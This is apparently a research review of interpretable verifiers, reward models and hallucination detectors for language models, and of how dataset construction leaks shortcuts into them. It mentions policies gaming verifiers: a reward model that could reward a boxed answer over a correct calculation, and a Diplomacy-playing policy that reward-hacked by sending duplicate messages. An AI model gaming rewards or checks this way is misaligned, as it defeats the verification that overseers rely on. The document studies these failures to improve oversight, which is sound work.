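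The best results on unfamiliar data come from the original Gemma. At a setting that wrongly flags 5% of human texts, the version with further-trained autoencoders and the threshold catches 89.2% of machine-written texts in the COLING test set, compared with 53.2% for the neural detector. With the existing autoencoders, however, adding the threshold at the same setting lowers the share caught from 81.8% to 61.3%, a much larger drop than one would expect from the AUROC.

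The autoencoders may contribute little to these gains. Dugan and colleagues suspect that Gemma had already learned to represent signs of machine-written text before anyone trained it as a detector. If so, a logistic regression on Gemma's raw activations might do equally well, but their comparison does not include one. Some of the gains may also be fragile, because the existing autoencoders' leading features on the COLING data include HTML attributes and software licence text, which reflect where a document came from more than who wrote it.

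### Comparison with ordinary probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran the missing comparison on other tasks. They trained probes, simple classifiers on a model's activations, for 113 yes-or-no tasks ranging from spotting front-page headlines to judging grammar. Ordinary probes used the raw activations, while autoencoder probes used up to 128 features, chosen because their average values differed most between the two classes.

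With so many methods and datasets, some autoencoder probe will beat the other methods on some dataset by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore picked the method that did best on validation data for each task, and tested whether adding autoencoder probes to the options improved results on test data. They ended up picking an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Autoencoder probes did not help with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels either. On eight tasks with altered test data, such as translated sentences, they often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

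Bricken and colleagues reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes in 2024. They took each feature's highest value across all tokens, as Dugan and colleagues do, instead of its value on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of datasets on which autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell back to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use all tokens. The results on unfamiliar text in the table above are compatible with these findings, because they compare features of the original Gemma with a fine-tuned network, not with a probe on the same activations. Dugan and colleagues regard interpretability, not accuracy, as the main benefit of such classifiers.

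However, ordinary probes can reveal some of the same problems. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82 but responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. An ordinary probe for the same task also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text.

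Both methods also found ungrammatical sentences that CoLA, a grammar dataset, labels as correct. On sentences where at least two of three language models disagreed with the CoLA label, a single feature agreed with the majority more often than the ordinary probe did. This is probably because the probe had fitted some of the wrong labels, which a classifier with one feature has little capacity to do. Autoencoders have two other advantages. Public websites already describe many of their features, and an autoencoder can split a verdict into several properties, while an ordinary probe gives only one.

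### A reward that adds up

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, applied the idea to reward models. Their system, SARM, starts from a Llama 3 model with 3 or 8 billion parameters. They trained an autoencoder on activations from the middle layer, using only the last token of each sentence because they wanted features of whole passages rather than single words. They then discarded the later layers and computed the reward r directly from the feature values z at the last token of an answer:

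r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M

For the larger model, M is 65,536, but the autoencoder keeps only the 192 strongest features and sets the rest to zero, so any reward is the sum of at most 192 contributions. Training fits the weights w to about 80,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. It minimises −log σ(r_better − r_worse), where σ is now the logistic function from the bridge example, so the loss falls as the better answer's reward rises relative to the other's. Changing one weight affects only the answers in which that feature is active, so developers can adjust a single preference. Zhang and colleagues report that SARM also outperforms conventional reward models.

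The sum is exact, but its terms are only as clear as their descriptions, which GPT-4o wrote from passages that activated each feature. It described feature 58353, which has a positive weight, as responding to technical or analytical contexts, such as calculations and programming. Zhang and colleagues count it among the features that reflect desirable behaviour such as technical competence. They print three passages that activate it, and two of them end with a final answer in a box, the usual format in mathematics datasets. The feature may respond only to technical content, or partly to the boxed answer. This matters if a policy trains against SARM, because adding a box is easier than getting the calculation right. Even if the feature responds only to technical content, it does not check whether a calculation is correct.

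Training could also change what a feature responds to. Zhang and colleagues froze the autoencoder but kept training the layers that feed into it. GPT-4o described the features after this training, so the descriptions apply to the finished model, but anyone who trains the model further would need to write and check them again.

### Whether a named statistic is a reason

A verifier doesn't need descriptions of features if it uses only statistics about them and ignores what they mean. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* to check single steps in a language model's written reasoning. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), replaces parts of Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce the output of a part of the network from that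 part's input, rather than to reproduce the input.

For each reasoning step, CRV draws a graph that connects the input tokens, the active features and the possible next tokens, with each connection weighted by its influence. It keeps the parts that account for about 80% of the influence on the output and computes three groups of statistics:

- **Global statistics:** the number of active features, and how certain the model is of its next token.
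- **Node statistics:** averages, maximums and spreads of the features' strength and influence, and their distribution across layers.
- **Topological statistics:** the shape of the graph, including its density.

A set of decision trees then uses these statistics to estimate whether the step is wrong. The table compares its AUROC with that of the best of ten other methods, which use the model's output probabilities or raw activations.

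| Test task | Best other method | CRV trained on the same task | CRV trained on one other task | CRV trained on all three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 0.588 | 0.759 | 0.458 to 0.616 | 0.652 |
| Arithmetic | 0.765 | 0.925 | 0.551 to 0.696 | 0.905 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.626 | 0.702 | 0.444 to 0.570 | 0.706 |

CRV is the most accurate method on every task it was trained on, but it is not accurate enough to use alone. To catch 95% of the wrong steps in the school problems, it would also have to flag about 80% of the correct ones. It transfers poorly to new tasks, sometimes doing worse than guessing.

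Graph density is an excellent feature by the standards of the previous section. It is the share of possible connections that are present, so a graph with 18 of 90 possible connections has a density of 0.2. Anyone who computes it from the same graph gets the same number. Zhao and colleagues show that the distribution of density differs between correct and incorrect steps in the school problems.

A topological statistic, however, gives a reviewer no reason to accept or reject a step. The reviewer cannot compare it with anything in the written reasoning, and has no account of why an error should change it. It might simply vary with the length or type of step. CRV keeps its lead on arithmetic expressions of equal length, so overall difficulty does not explain all of its accuracy, but the steps within one expression still differ. CRV also transfers poorly between tasks, so a statistic that indicates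 errors in one task may indicate nothing in another. At least on arithmetic, removing the topological statistics reduces the AUROC least, from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing the node statistics lowers it to 0.883.

Zhao and colleagues came closer to finding a reason when they traced a flagged step to a single feature. The model had to work out 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the remaining 7. A feature associated with multiplication was unusually active at that step. When they set the feature to zero and let the model continue, the model added 7 to 14 and reached the correct answer of 147.

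A reviewer can check the explanation "the model multiplied too early" against the rules of arithmetic. But the researchers found it by tracing the graph back from the classifier's statistics, which do not record what any feature stands for. The experiment is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it shows only that the feature drives multiplication, and addition was the obvious next step once multiplication was suppressed. Zhao and colleagues corrected one other error by strengthening a feature, and they present both corrections as a proof of concept.

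### Where descriptions fail

Many descriptions are too broad. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in their data, Gemini will probably describe the feature as responding to the word "Tom". The description will also get a perfect score, because the documents used for scoring come from the same data. The error shows up only in text where "Tom" appears without "Hello" before it.

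To see how often the descriptions were too broad, they had language models turn some of them into search patterns, and compared the matches with the places where the features were active. About half of the descriptions were almost perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. The check was informal and probably covered the easier descriptions, because a search pattern can capture wording but not meaning. In a separate paraphrasing test, rewriting a text to remove a described property usually moved the detector's score in the expected direction, which is some evidence in favour of the descriptions.

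A description that is too broad can hide why a verifier fails on new data. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a feature described as "mentions of living rooms". It identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99, which fell to 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French. They then tested the phrase in 15 other languages. The feature responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one, which a reviewer would have had no reason to expect from the description.

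Other descriptions are wrong. A feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 had the description "names of researchers and scientific authors". A reviewer might delete it as irrelevant and lose a good feature. A third kind of description is accurate but shows that the feature should not affect the verdict. The best feature for identifying headlines from Barack Obama's presidency responds to "strings of numbers, often with mathematical notations".

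Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to improve three probes that did badly on altered data by removing features that looked irrelevant. A language model ranked eight features per probe by relevance, based on their descriptions. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC of two of the three probes, by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than they had lost on the altered data. Most of the loss came from features that looked relevant but did not generalise, such as the one for living rooms.

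### Keeping the words and discarding the features

The strictest test of a feature's description is to discard the feature and use only the description. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, as part of a larger study of how much of human preference people can put into words. They collected 2.8 million texts with records of real decisions, such as votes on stories, paper acceptances and code merges. For each task, they compared an opaque model trained on the texts with written criteria that a language-model judge applied one by one.

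One source of criteria was HypotheSAEs, a method that trains sparse autoencoders on numerical summaries of whole texts. It selects the 20 features that best separate the labels, and a language model names each feature from the texts that activate it most. The judge sees only the resulting criterion. These criteria averaged an AUROC of 0.55 or 0.56 over 14 tasks, depending on the implementation. HypoGeniC, which also writes at most 20 criteria but revises them in response to misclassified examples, averaged 0.62, and the opaque model averaged 0.73.

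The comparison does not show where HypotheSAEs loses accuracy. The features may predict the labels badly, the descriptions may not capture the features, or the judge may apply the descriptions to different texts than the ones that activate the features. But a verifier that keeps only the descriptions is exposed to all three problems.

Better criteria narrow the gap without closing it. Spangher and colleagues express what criteria capture as a share of what the opaque model can predict beyond guessing:

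share = (AUROC of criteria − 0.5) / (AUROC of opaque model − 0.5)

For votes on short stories, their own criteria, combined with simple programs, reached an AUROC of 0.665, compared with 0.792 for the opaque model. The criteria therefore achieved 57% of the opaque model's improvement over chance (0.5). Even when they pooled the criteria from every method, the opaque model remained ahead on 13 of the 14 tasks. Some of its lead came from shortcuts. When they corrected the opaque story model for 70 properties that they considered irrelevant, such as blank lines between short paragraphs, its AUROC fell by about 0.05, but it still beat the criteria.

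Written criteria can also contain shortcuts, sometimes under names that make them sound legitimate. To test their audit, Spangher and colleagues added a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones. They then wrote a criterion that detected the mark but called it "typographic closure after the punchline", which suggests comic craft. This criterion predicted popularity with an AUROC of 0.70 across all the jokes, but only 0.50 among jokes with the mark or among jokes without it. Their audit caught the criterion by using statistical tests as well as its name.

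The audit also led them to reject some of their labels and earlier results. One task was to predict whether solutions to a set of programming problems took the same approach as the published explanation. Two thirds of the positive examples were near-copies of that explanation, and without them the AUROC fell from 0.686 to 0.568. They also dropped a label used for contributions to a mathematics library, because it recorded whether reviewers had opened any discussion threads, which measures friction in review rather than acceptance.

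In the code data, breaking a previously passing test seemed to multiply a change's odds of rejection by four. About half of these cases came from batches that contained only rejected changes because of how the researchers had collected them. In a corrected analysis, the odds rose by a factor of about 1.7. The feature was clear, relevant and computed by running the code, but most of its apparent importance came from how the dataset was built.

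## How dataset construction leaks into a verifier's features

Text collections rarely include matching sets of right and wrong answers, so dataset builders damage correct answers by rule, label a model's freely generated answers with an automatic metric, or have a language model write wrong answers. Each method can leave traces that predict the label, and a clearly named, exactly defined feature can pick up these traces as easily as an opaque network can.

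| How right and wrong answers come to differ | Features that pick it up |
|---|---|
| People wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones | Rare words, sentence rhythm, parts of speech, autoencoder features for machine-written text |
| A fixed recipe turned right answers into wrong ones | Counts of whatever the recipe changes, such as negations, numbers or comparison signs |
| The prompt contains the answers | Overlap between answer and prompt, and anything computed from the model's activations |
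| Right and wrong answers differ in length or wording | Word count, negation count, hedging |

### Four ways in

MedHallu, a benchmark of medical questions, takes its correct answers from PubMedQA, a collection of questions about medical research. A language model wrote the hallucinated answers. A feature that detects machine-written prose can therefore predict the label on this benchmark but not in actual use, because a verifier of language model outputs scores only machine-written answers.

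Making wrong answers by a recipe leaves narrower traces. One detector that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested is trained on answers that a program has corrupted, for example by swapping a name, changing a number or flipping a negation. If the flips mostly insert "not", a count of negation words will predict the label in the training data but be of little use elsewhere. Other recipes barely change the text. Xin inspected ten programming questions from GooseReason, a collection of 700,000 multiple-choice questions, and in all ten the wrong options changed a single token of the right one, such as "<" to ">". Length and rhythm stay the same, so most surface features can't separate right options from wrong ones.

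When the prompt contains the answers, the trace can be in the prompt rather than in the answer being judged. Hussain and Kantarcioglu illustrate a layout in which the prompt marks one answer as correct and the other as a hallucination. A verifier could exploit this through a feature that measures overlap with the prompt, or through one taken from inside the network, because activations depend on everything the model has processed so far.

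Differences in length and wording often result from one of the other three routes, but they are the easiest to measure.

### What six surface features can predict

Namjoo and colleagues measured how well such differences predict correctness on their own. They computed six features from each answer without looking at the question:

- the number of negation words
- whether the answer opens with a negation
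- the rate of hedging words, such as "probably"
- the number of words
- the average length of a word
- the share of distinct words

The two-choice version of TruthfulQA has one true and one false answer to each of 790 questions. In five-fold cross-validation, split by question so that the test questions were always unseen, a logistic regression classifier reached an AUROC of 0.715. This fell to 0.592 without the two negation features.

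Most of the signal comes from three words. "No" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, "not" in 96 true and 38 false, and "nothing" in 61 true and no false ones. A verifier trained on this data could report "contains a negation" as a reason for accepting an answer. Anyone could confirm that the answer contains a negation, but that would not be a reason to believe it.

The same six features reached an AUROC of 0.973 on HaluEval's question-answering part, which fell to 0.544 when Namjoo and colleagues removed the three that measure length and word variety. On MedHallu, all six reached 0.821 and word count alone reached 0.710, so the human and machine answers differ in more than length. Other datasets are much cleaner. The features scored 0.509 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and 0.500 on RTE, a small test of whether one sentence implies another.

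A low score rules out only the traces that these features can express. Namjoo and colleagues point out that a test run without the question will miss any trace that appears only when question and answer are read together.

Surface-only baselines are also useful when a verifier's features look more sophisticated. Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, turned written reasoning into graphs of which step depends on which. A neural network given only the graph predicted whether the reasoning led to a correct answer with 64.8% to 70.5% accuracy across three language models. A length-based baseline reached 57.6% to 65.9%, so the graph improved accuracy by only 3 to 8 percentage points. A classifier that used only summary statistics of the graph, including its density, did worse than the length-based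 baseline.

### Length in answers that a model wrote freely

Using a model's own answers removes the difference in authorship, but the labels can still correlate with length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines hallucination detectors on three sets of factual questions, with answers by Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Much of the earlier work had labelled such answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. Answers scoring below 0.3 count as hallucinations.

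Suppose the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and the reference is "1813". A model replies, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813". One of its twelve words matches, so its precision is 1/12, and it contains the whole reference, so its recall is 1. ROUGE-L combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2/13 ≈ 0.15

When the reference is a single word, an answer of n words that contains it gets a ROUGE-L score of 2/(n + 1), so every answer of six words or more is labelled a hallucination, even if it is correct. On one dataset, ROUGE-L marked 7.8% of Mistral's answers as correct, while GPT-4o-mini, which compared each answer's meaning with the reference, accepted 39.0%.

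A detector that penalises length does very well against such labels. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the three datasets, for answer length in words or tokens and for two established detectors. Eigenscore measures how consistent the model's activations are across several sampled answers, and semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary in meaning.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L labels | Llama, GPT-4o-mini labels | Mistral, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral, GPT-4o-mini labels |
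|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |

With ROUGE-L labels, answer length outperforms both detectors. With the better labels, it no longer does, but it still performs well above chance. Eigenscore also does worse with the better labels, probably because it partly measures length. Its correlation with answer length is 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. When the prompt included five example answers, the average length of ten sampled answers scored 0.713 for Mistral, close to semantic entropy's 0.732.

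Some of the remaining length effect may come from the labelling, because refusals counted as hallucinations and a polite refusal is longer than a one-word answer. Refusals cannot explain all of it, since Mistral refused only 2% of the questions in one dataset when prompted without example answers, and length still reached 0.634 there. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that models elaborate to keep a wrong answer coherent, and that one mistake leads to others.

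Word count can get its weight from how a dataset was built, from its labels, or from a real tendency of language models, and the weight looks the same in each case. Its sign also differs between kinds of verifier. Reward models learn from preference data that longer answers are better, while hallucination detectors trained on the data discussed here learn that they are worse.

### A text-only control for hallucination detectors

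Detectors that use a model's internal activations may still pick up such traces, even though nobody gives them a word count. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 hallucination detectors, most of which use activations, on Llama 3.3 70B and six datasets, and ran a few of them on eleven other models. They report that the prompts in four datasets contain both a correct and a hallucinated answer. In the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, a model answered freely, and experts or an automated judge labelled the answers.

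They compared each detector with a control that uses only text:

s = cos(tfidf(r_hal), tfidf(r_ref))

Here r_hal is the hallucinated answer and r_ref is the correct one. The tfidf function turns a text into a list of numbers, one per word. A word's number is higher if the word is frequent in that text and rare elsewhere. The cosine between two lists is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words. In the bridge example, the short answers "1932" and "1923" would score 0, while the two long sentences that differ only in the year would score close to 1.

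The control reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, compared with 0.96 for DRIFT, the detector Hussain and Kantarcioglu propose, which is a logistic regression on how activations change between layers. When they had the model write its own answers to HaluEval's questions, DRIFT's AUROC fell to 0.62, reducing its margin over chance (0.5) to about a quarter of what it had been.

This drop is large, but it could come from either or both of two changes. Live generation removes the answers from the prompt, and it also replaces the long hallucinations that ChatGPT wrote for HaluEval with the model's own mistakes. The control doesn't separate these changes either, because it compares the wording of the two answers and doesn't account for whether the prompt contains them.

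The control also needs both answers in a pair, while a verifier in use has only one. The control therefore measures how different the two answers are, rather than what a verifier could learn from either. The formula also gives one number per pair, but an AUROC requires one per answer, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu do not explain how they convert between them. The six features of Namjoo and colleagues avoid this problem because each answer has its own values.

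#### Where the text and the main table disagree

| Statement in the text | Main table |
|---|---|
| The control scores about 0.50 on the two datasets with freely written answers | 0.77 on HaluBench, not applicable on RAGTruth |
| All detectors score between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth | Scores run from 0.39 to 0.78 |
| Five established detectors score between 0.49 and 0.62 on HaluBench | Scores run from 0.31 to 0.67 |
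| A detector within 0.05 of the control gets a warning mark | DRIFT's 0.96 on HaluEval has no mark, and the table lists it as the best result free of artifacts |

The first disagreement affects the main positive finding, that DRIFT and an older detector, SAPLMA, both reach 0.91 on HaluBench. The control scores 0.77 on HaluBench, higher than on MedHallu (0.71) or TruthfulQA (0.69), two of the datasets that Hussain and Kantarcioglu consider contaminated. Namjoo and colleagues offer a reason. Of HaluBench's 14,900 test examples, 10,000 were copied from HaluEval, labels included, and the six surface features reach 0.971 on those examples. If Hussain and Kantarcioglu drew their 500 HaluBench examples at random, about two thirds came from HaluEval, and some of the 0.91 may reflect answer length. Shared examples would also explain why DRIFT transfers unusually well from HaluEval to HaluBench.

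Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that no detector beats guessing on RAGTruth and that the benchmark is unsolved. But their table reports 0.78 for another of their own detectors, which measures how much activations vary across ten sampled answers, so either the figure or the conclusion is wrong.

The paper's other tables add to the uncertainty. DRIFT's score on HaluEval is 0.96 in the main table, 0.91 in a table that verifies high scores, and 0.64 in one on transfer between datasets. On MedHallu, the three scores are 0.55, 0.89 and 0.40. The paper also reports that the control explains 81% of the variation in detectors' scores on the four contaminated datasets. That is hard to reconcile with the control having only one value per dataset, because the detectors' scores on HaluEval alone range from 0.43 to 1.00.

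The warning about HaluEval still holds despite all this, because Namjoo and colleagues reached nearly the same figure by a different method. The claims about which detectors still work on clean data are much less certain.

### Training a simple model on the benchmark

A fixed list of features can detect only the traces that someone thought to list. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a model to search for others. The paper studies benchmarks with questions about images and videos, where the shortcut is to answer without using the image or video. The procedure would work for any other benchmark where the solver is supposed to need a particular input.

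They again use five-fold cross-validation, training Qwen2-7B, a text-only language model, on the questions and answers in four parts of the benchmark and testing it on the fifth without the images. They then subtract the model's score without this training to separate what it already knew from what it learned on the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training on the other parts |
|---|---|---|
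| VSI-Bench (spatial questions about videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench (counting, depth and position in images) | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| MMMU (university-level questions) | 34.2 | 33.6 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench use templated questions whose answers follow patterns. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". When a CV-Bench question asks which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that include them. The model learned almost nothing on MMMU, but GPT-4o answers 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, presumably from general knowledge. MMMU would therefore look like the worst of the three in an ordinary test without images, although its questions contain the fewest patterns to learn.

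Brown and colleagues also built a readable version from decision trees with hand-written features. For questions about an object's size, the average size of that kind of object in the training data accounts for 97% of the trees' total feature importance. Nearly all dishwashers are about 90 centimetres in their longest dimension, so a model can estimate their size without the video. A designer can act on this, for example by dropping dishwashers or sampling objects that vary more in size.

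#### A check on the audit's own features

Features like these can leak the label and make the audit worthless. The average size of dishwashers in the training parts is a fair feature, because an auditor can compute it without knowing the answer to the question under test. Brown and colleagues had also written features that looked up how often the correct answer to the question under test had been correct in the training parts. Computing these features requires knowing the correct answer, so they leak the label to the classifier.

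They test for this by shuffling the labels of the held-out questions and computing the features again. If any value changes, the feature depends on the label, and they exclude it. The test would work for any verifier with engineered features, but it detects only this fault. Word count, for example, passes because shuffling the labels doesn't change the number of words in an answer.

The way an auditor splits the data also affects the result. In VSI-Bench, several questions can be about the same room. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a room in the same part of the split, the decision trees' score fell from 43.0 to 38.8, so some of the original score came from recognizing particular rooms. Namjoo and colleagues similarly kept both answers to a question together.

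### Pruning the benchmark

Once an audit has found a trace, the designers can remove the examples that carry it. This differs from removing a feature from a verifier, because the feature stays available and only loses its connection with the label. Namjoo and colleagues do this with a procedure called Audit-Prune:

1. Fit the six-feature logistic regression to all pairs of answers.
2. Score each pair by how strongly it reinforces the classifier's shortcuts.
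3. Remove the pair with the highest score, refit, and repeat until the cross-validated AUROC is at most 0.53.
4. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that keep the AUROC at or below 0.53.

The score of a pair is

b = Σ |β_f| × |Δz_f|

where β_f is the weight of feature f, and Δz_f is the difference between the correct and the incorrect answer on that feature, in standard deviations. The sum includes only features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset as a whole. Suppose that correct answers tend to contain more negations and more words, and that the weights are 0.7 and 0.1. If a pair's correct answer has two standard deviations more negations but one fewer words, its score is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. Length adds nothing, because on length this pair works against the shortcut.

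Audit-Prune reached an AUROC of 0.528 by keeping 476 of TruthfulQA's 790 pairs, including 89 that it had removed and then restored. Refitting after each removal was necessary to get this low, because a version that scored the pairs only once could not get below 0.583.

The pruned benchmark has a different mix of topics. It keeps 6 of 22 questions about superstitions and 1 of 10 about politics, but all 9 in the "subjective" category. The loss of superstition questions would be expected if negation is often the natural reply to a superstition. The procedure removes both traces of construction and natural correlates, because it can't distinguish between them. The rankings of 14 language models on the pruned and full sets have a correlation of 0.915, slightly below the average of 0.961 for random subsets of the same size.

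To see whether pruning helps, Namjoo and colleagues trained nine classifiers on language models' numerical representations of TruthfulQA answers, using either the full dataset or the pruned one. For the test, they had a language model write 131 new questions and pairs of answers with the cues reversed, and checked the answers against written sources. The false answers open with a negation, hedge and run long, as in "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice", while the true answers are short, plain assertions. A classifier based on Llama 3.2 3B picked the true answer in 26.7% of cases when trained on the full dataset, far worse than guessing, and in 45.0% when trained on the pruned one. Five of the nine classifiers improved by a statistically significant margin, and training on random subsets of the same size brought no comparable gain. On questions with naturally written answers,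 pruning made no significant difference to any of the nine.

The six-feature classifier got every reversed question wrong, even after training on the pruned data. Its AUROC of 0.528 means that its features retained very little predictive signal. But the classifier picks whichever answer in a pair scores higher, so even a slight remaining tendency to score negation higher is enough when the answers in every pair differ so strongly. Pruning that looks nearly complete on the original benchmark can therefore leave a verifier fully exposed to answers written to exploit the cues.

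Brown and colleagues found that the result of pruning also depends on the audit used to choose which questions to remove. Their handwritten filters removed 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench. A model they had trained on similar questions then scored 32.0 without the video, down from 44.7, and 48.7 with it, down from 57.1. The gap between the two scores grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas random removal left it unchanged. Automatic pruning at the same rate produced gaps of 14.1 to 14.7 points. But the selections made with the language model and with the decision trees shared only 68 questions out of 1,132, so a benchmark pruned with one audit may still contain many questions that another would remove.

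### A detectable trace that training did not exploit

All these audits measure what a classifier could learn from a dataset. Xin also tested whether a policy does learn it, in an audit of GooseReason, where the right options come from real documents and the wrong ones from a language model. A classifier given five statistics, such as the rate of rare words and the variation in sentence length, separated right options from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.562 across all 315,499 options, and about 0.58 on mathematics and on general science.

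On code the AUROC was 0.416, worse than guessing. Xin attributes this to the one-token changes, which make right and wrong options nearly identical, but that would explain a score near 0.5, not one well below it. A more likely cause is how Xin split the data. If a wrong option is in the training set and the nearly identical right option is in the test set, a classifier that memorises examples will label the right option as wrong. Xin does not mention keeping all the options for a question in the same set. The results fit this explanation, because the 0.416 comes from decision trees, which can memorise examples, while a logistic regression on the same features scored 0.503.

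For the second stage, Xin made a control dataset by having a model rewrite every option, right and wrong, so that authorship no longer predicted the label. For code, the model changed only names, comments and formatting, so that it would not fix the errors. Xin then trained one policy on the original data and one on the rewritten data, and tested both on 900 questions, each in three versions. If a policy relies on traces of authorship, restoring one wrong option to its original wording should lower the policy's accuracy.

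| Training data | Original options | All options rewritten | One wrong option restored | Drop from restoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.3% | 21.2% | 19.1% | 2.1 points |
| Rewritten | 29.9% | 23.3% | 20.7% | 2.7 points |

The policy trained on the original data lost no more accuracy than the other policy. Xin takes this as evidence that training did not measurably increase the first policy's reliance on the trace.

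This evidence is weak. Guessing among four options yields 25%, so neither policy had learned much about the task, let alone about subtle statistics of the wording. The trace was already faint, and the two drops differ by about five answers out of 900. The test may also be unable to detect a learned preference for human prose, because a language model wrote the restored option and a policy with that preference would have no reason to choose it.

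HaluEval is a clearer example, if Hussain and Kantarcioglu's figures can be trusted. Word count is almost enough to predict its labels, yet 15 of their 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.58. One of these, SAPLMA, reached only 0.54 even though it was trained on HaluEval's labels. So even when the training data contains a strong trace of how it was built, we have to examine the fitted verifier to find out whether it uses that trace.

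## Whether reviewers find shortcuts when the features are visible

If a verifier has readable features, a reviewer can search them for shortcuts. Few experiments have measured how often people find shortcuts, and none has done so in exactly this setting.

### What a reviewer does with a feature list

A careful review takes five steps, and a shortcut can escape at each of them.

1. Rank the features by their influence on the score. A large verifier has too many features to read, and Zhang and colleagues call it infeasible to interpret those of their reward model by hand. If several overlapping features share a shortcut, none of them may reach the top of the ranking.
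2. Read the definitions of the leading features. If a definition is wrong or too broad, the reviewer ends up judging a feature that the verifier does not have.
3. Count how often each feature occurs in good and in bad outputs. Shortcuts have lopsided counts, but so do good features.
4. Form a suspicion. This takes knowledge of the task or of how the data came about, which the list does not supply. TraceSQL's developers, for example, saw no warning in its three strongest features.
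5. Test the suspicion by changing the property in some texts and checking whether the score moves. It is hard to change one property of a text and nothing else.

The ranking in step 1 can depend heavily on how the reviewer computes it. Filippova and Ebert (2022), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, describe an experiment they ran with Jasmijn Bastings and others. They inserted two nonsense words, "zeroa" and "onea", into some sentences in a set of film reviews. Whenever both words appeared, their order determined the label. A neural network trained on this data classified every altered test sentence correctly, while one trained on the original data did no better than chance, so the first network must have used the planted words.

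The researchers then had four methods rank the words in each sentence by influence. The planted words took 100% of the top places with the best method, 78% and 71% with two popular ones (LIME and integrated gradients), and 31% with the worst. Single-word shortcuts were easy to find, but some methods miss shortcuts made of two features. Decision trees such as TraceSQL's can combine features, so they could contain such shortcuts. A logistic regression avoids this problem because its contributions are exact. No people took part in the experiment, so it shows only whether a reviewer would be shown a shortcut.

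### Recent experiments with people

No controlled study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given reviewers a language model verifier or reward model with a known shortcut and counted how many found it. The closest experiment studied a policy instead. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest, and looked for changes in its behaviour during training. They ran the game transcripts through a second model, extracted sparse autoencoder features, and had a language model describe the features and group similar ones. Each group became a hypothesis, such as that the policy increasingly plays the part of an emperor. Other hypotheses came from language models that summarised the transcripts.

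Three developers of the game environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing where each came from. The table shows how often they judged a hypothesis worth exploring and easy to apply to new examples.

| Source of the hypothesis | Worth exploring | Easy to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of the transcripts | 90% | 86% |
| Groups of features | 85% | 83% |
| Single features | 63% | 72% |

In a second study, 32 volunteers saw pairs of short excerpts and decided which came later in training, with and without a hypothesis to guide them. Accuracy rose for 7 of the 12 hypotheses from groups of features but for only 1 of the 6 from summaries, the source that the developers had rated highest. The best hypothesis raised accuracy by 52 percentage points. A hypothesis about foreign language use lowered it by 28 points, and several of its pairs contained no foreign language. The 277 responses average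 only about 15 per hypothesis, so the individual effects are rough estimates. Still, the study gives good reason not to treat a reviewer's opinion that a feature is helpful as evidence that it is.

Language models did much better than people at the same kind of task, and 26 of 29 hypotheses from groups of features significantly improved their performance. But in that test, Yan and colleagues chose the excerpt from the predicted stage of training because it contained the behaviour, so the hypotheses helped more than they would have on random excerpts. Developers who substitute a language model for a human reviewer may therefore get too favourable a result.

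The features did help Yan and colleagues find a case of reward hacking. The policy earned 0.02 points for each message it sent during certain phases of the game, and one feature picked out duplicate messages. While examining these by hand, the researchers noticed that the policy had also begun writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A plain text search confirmed both patterns. The duplicate messages did not surprise the researchers, because they had written the reward and knew it encouraged them. A reviewer without that knowledge would have had less reason to look further.

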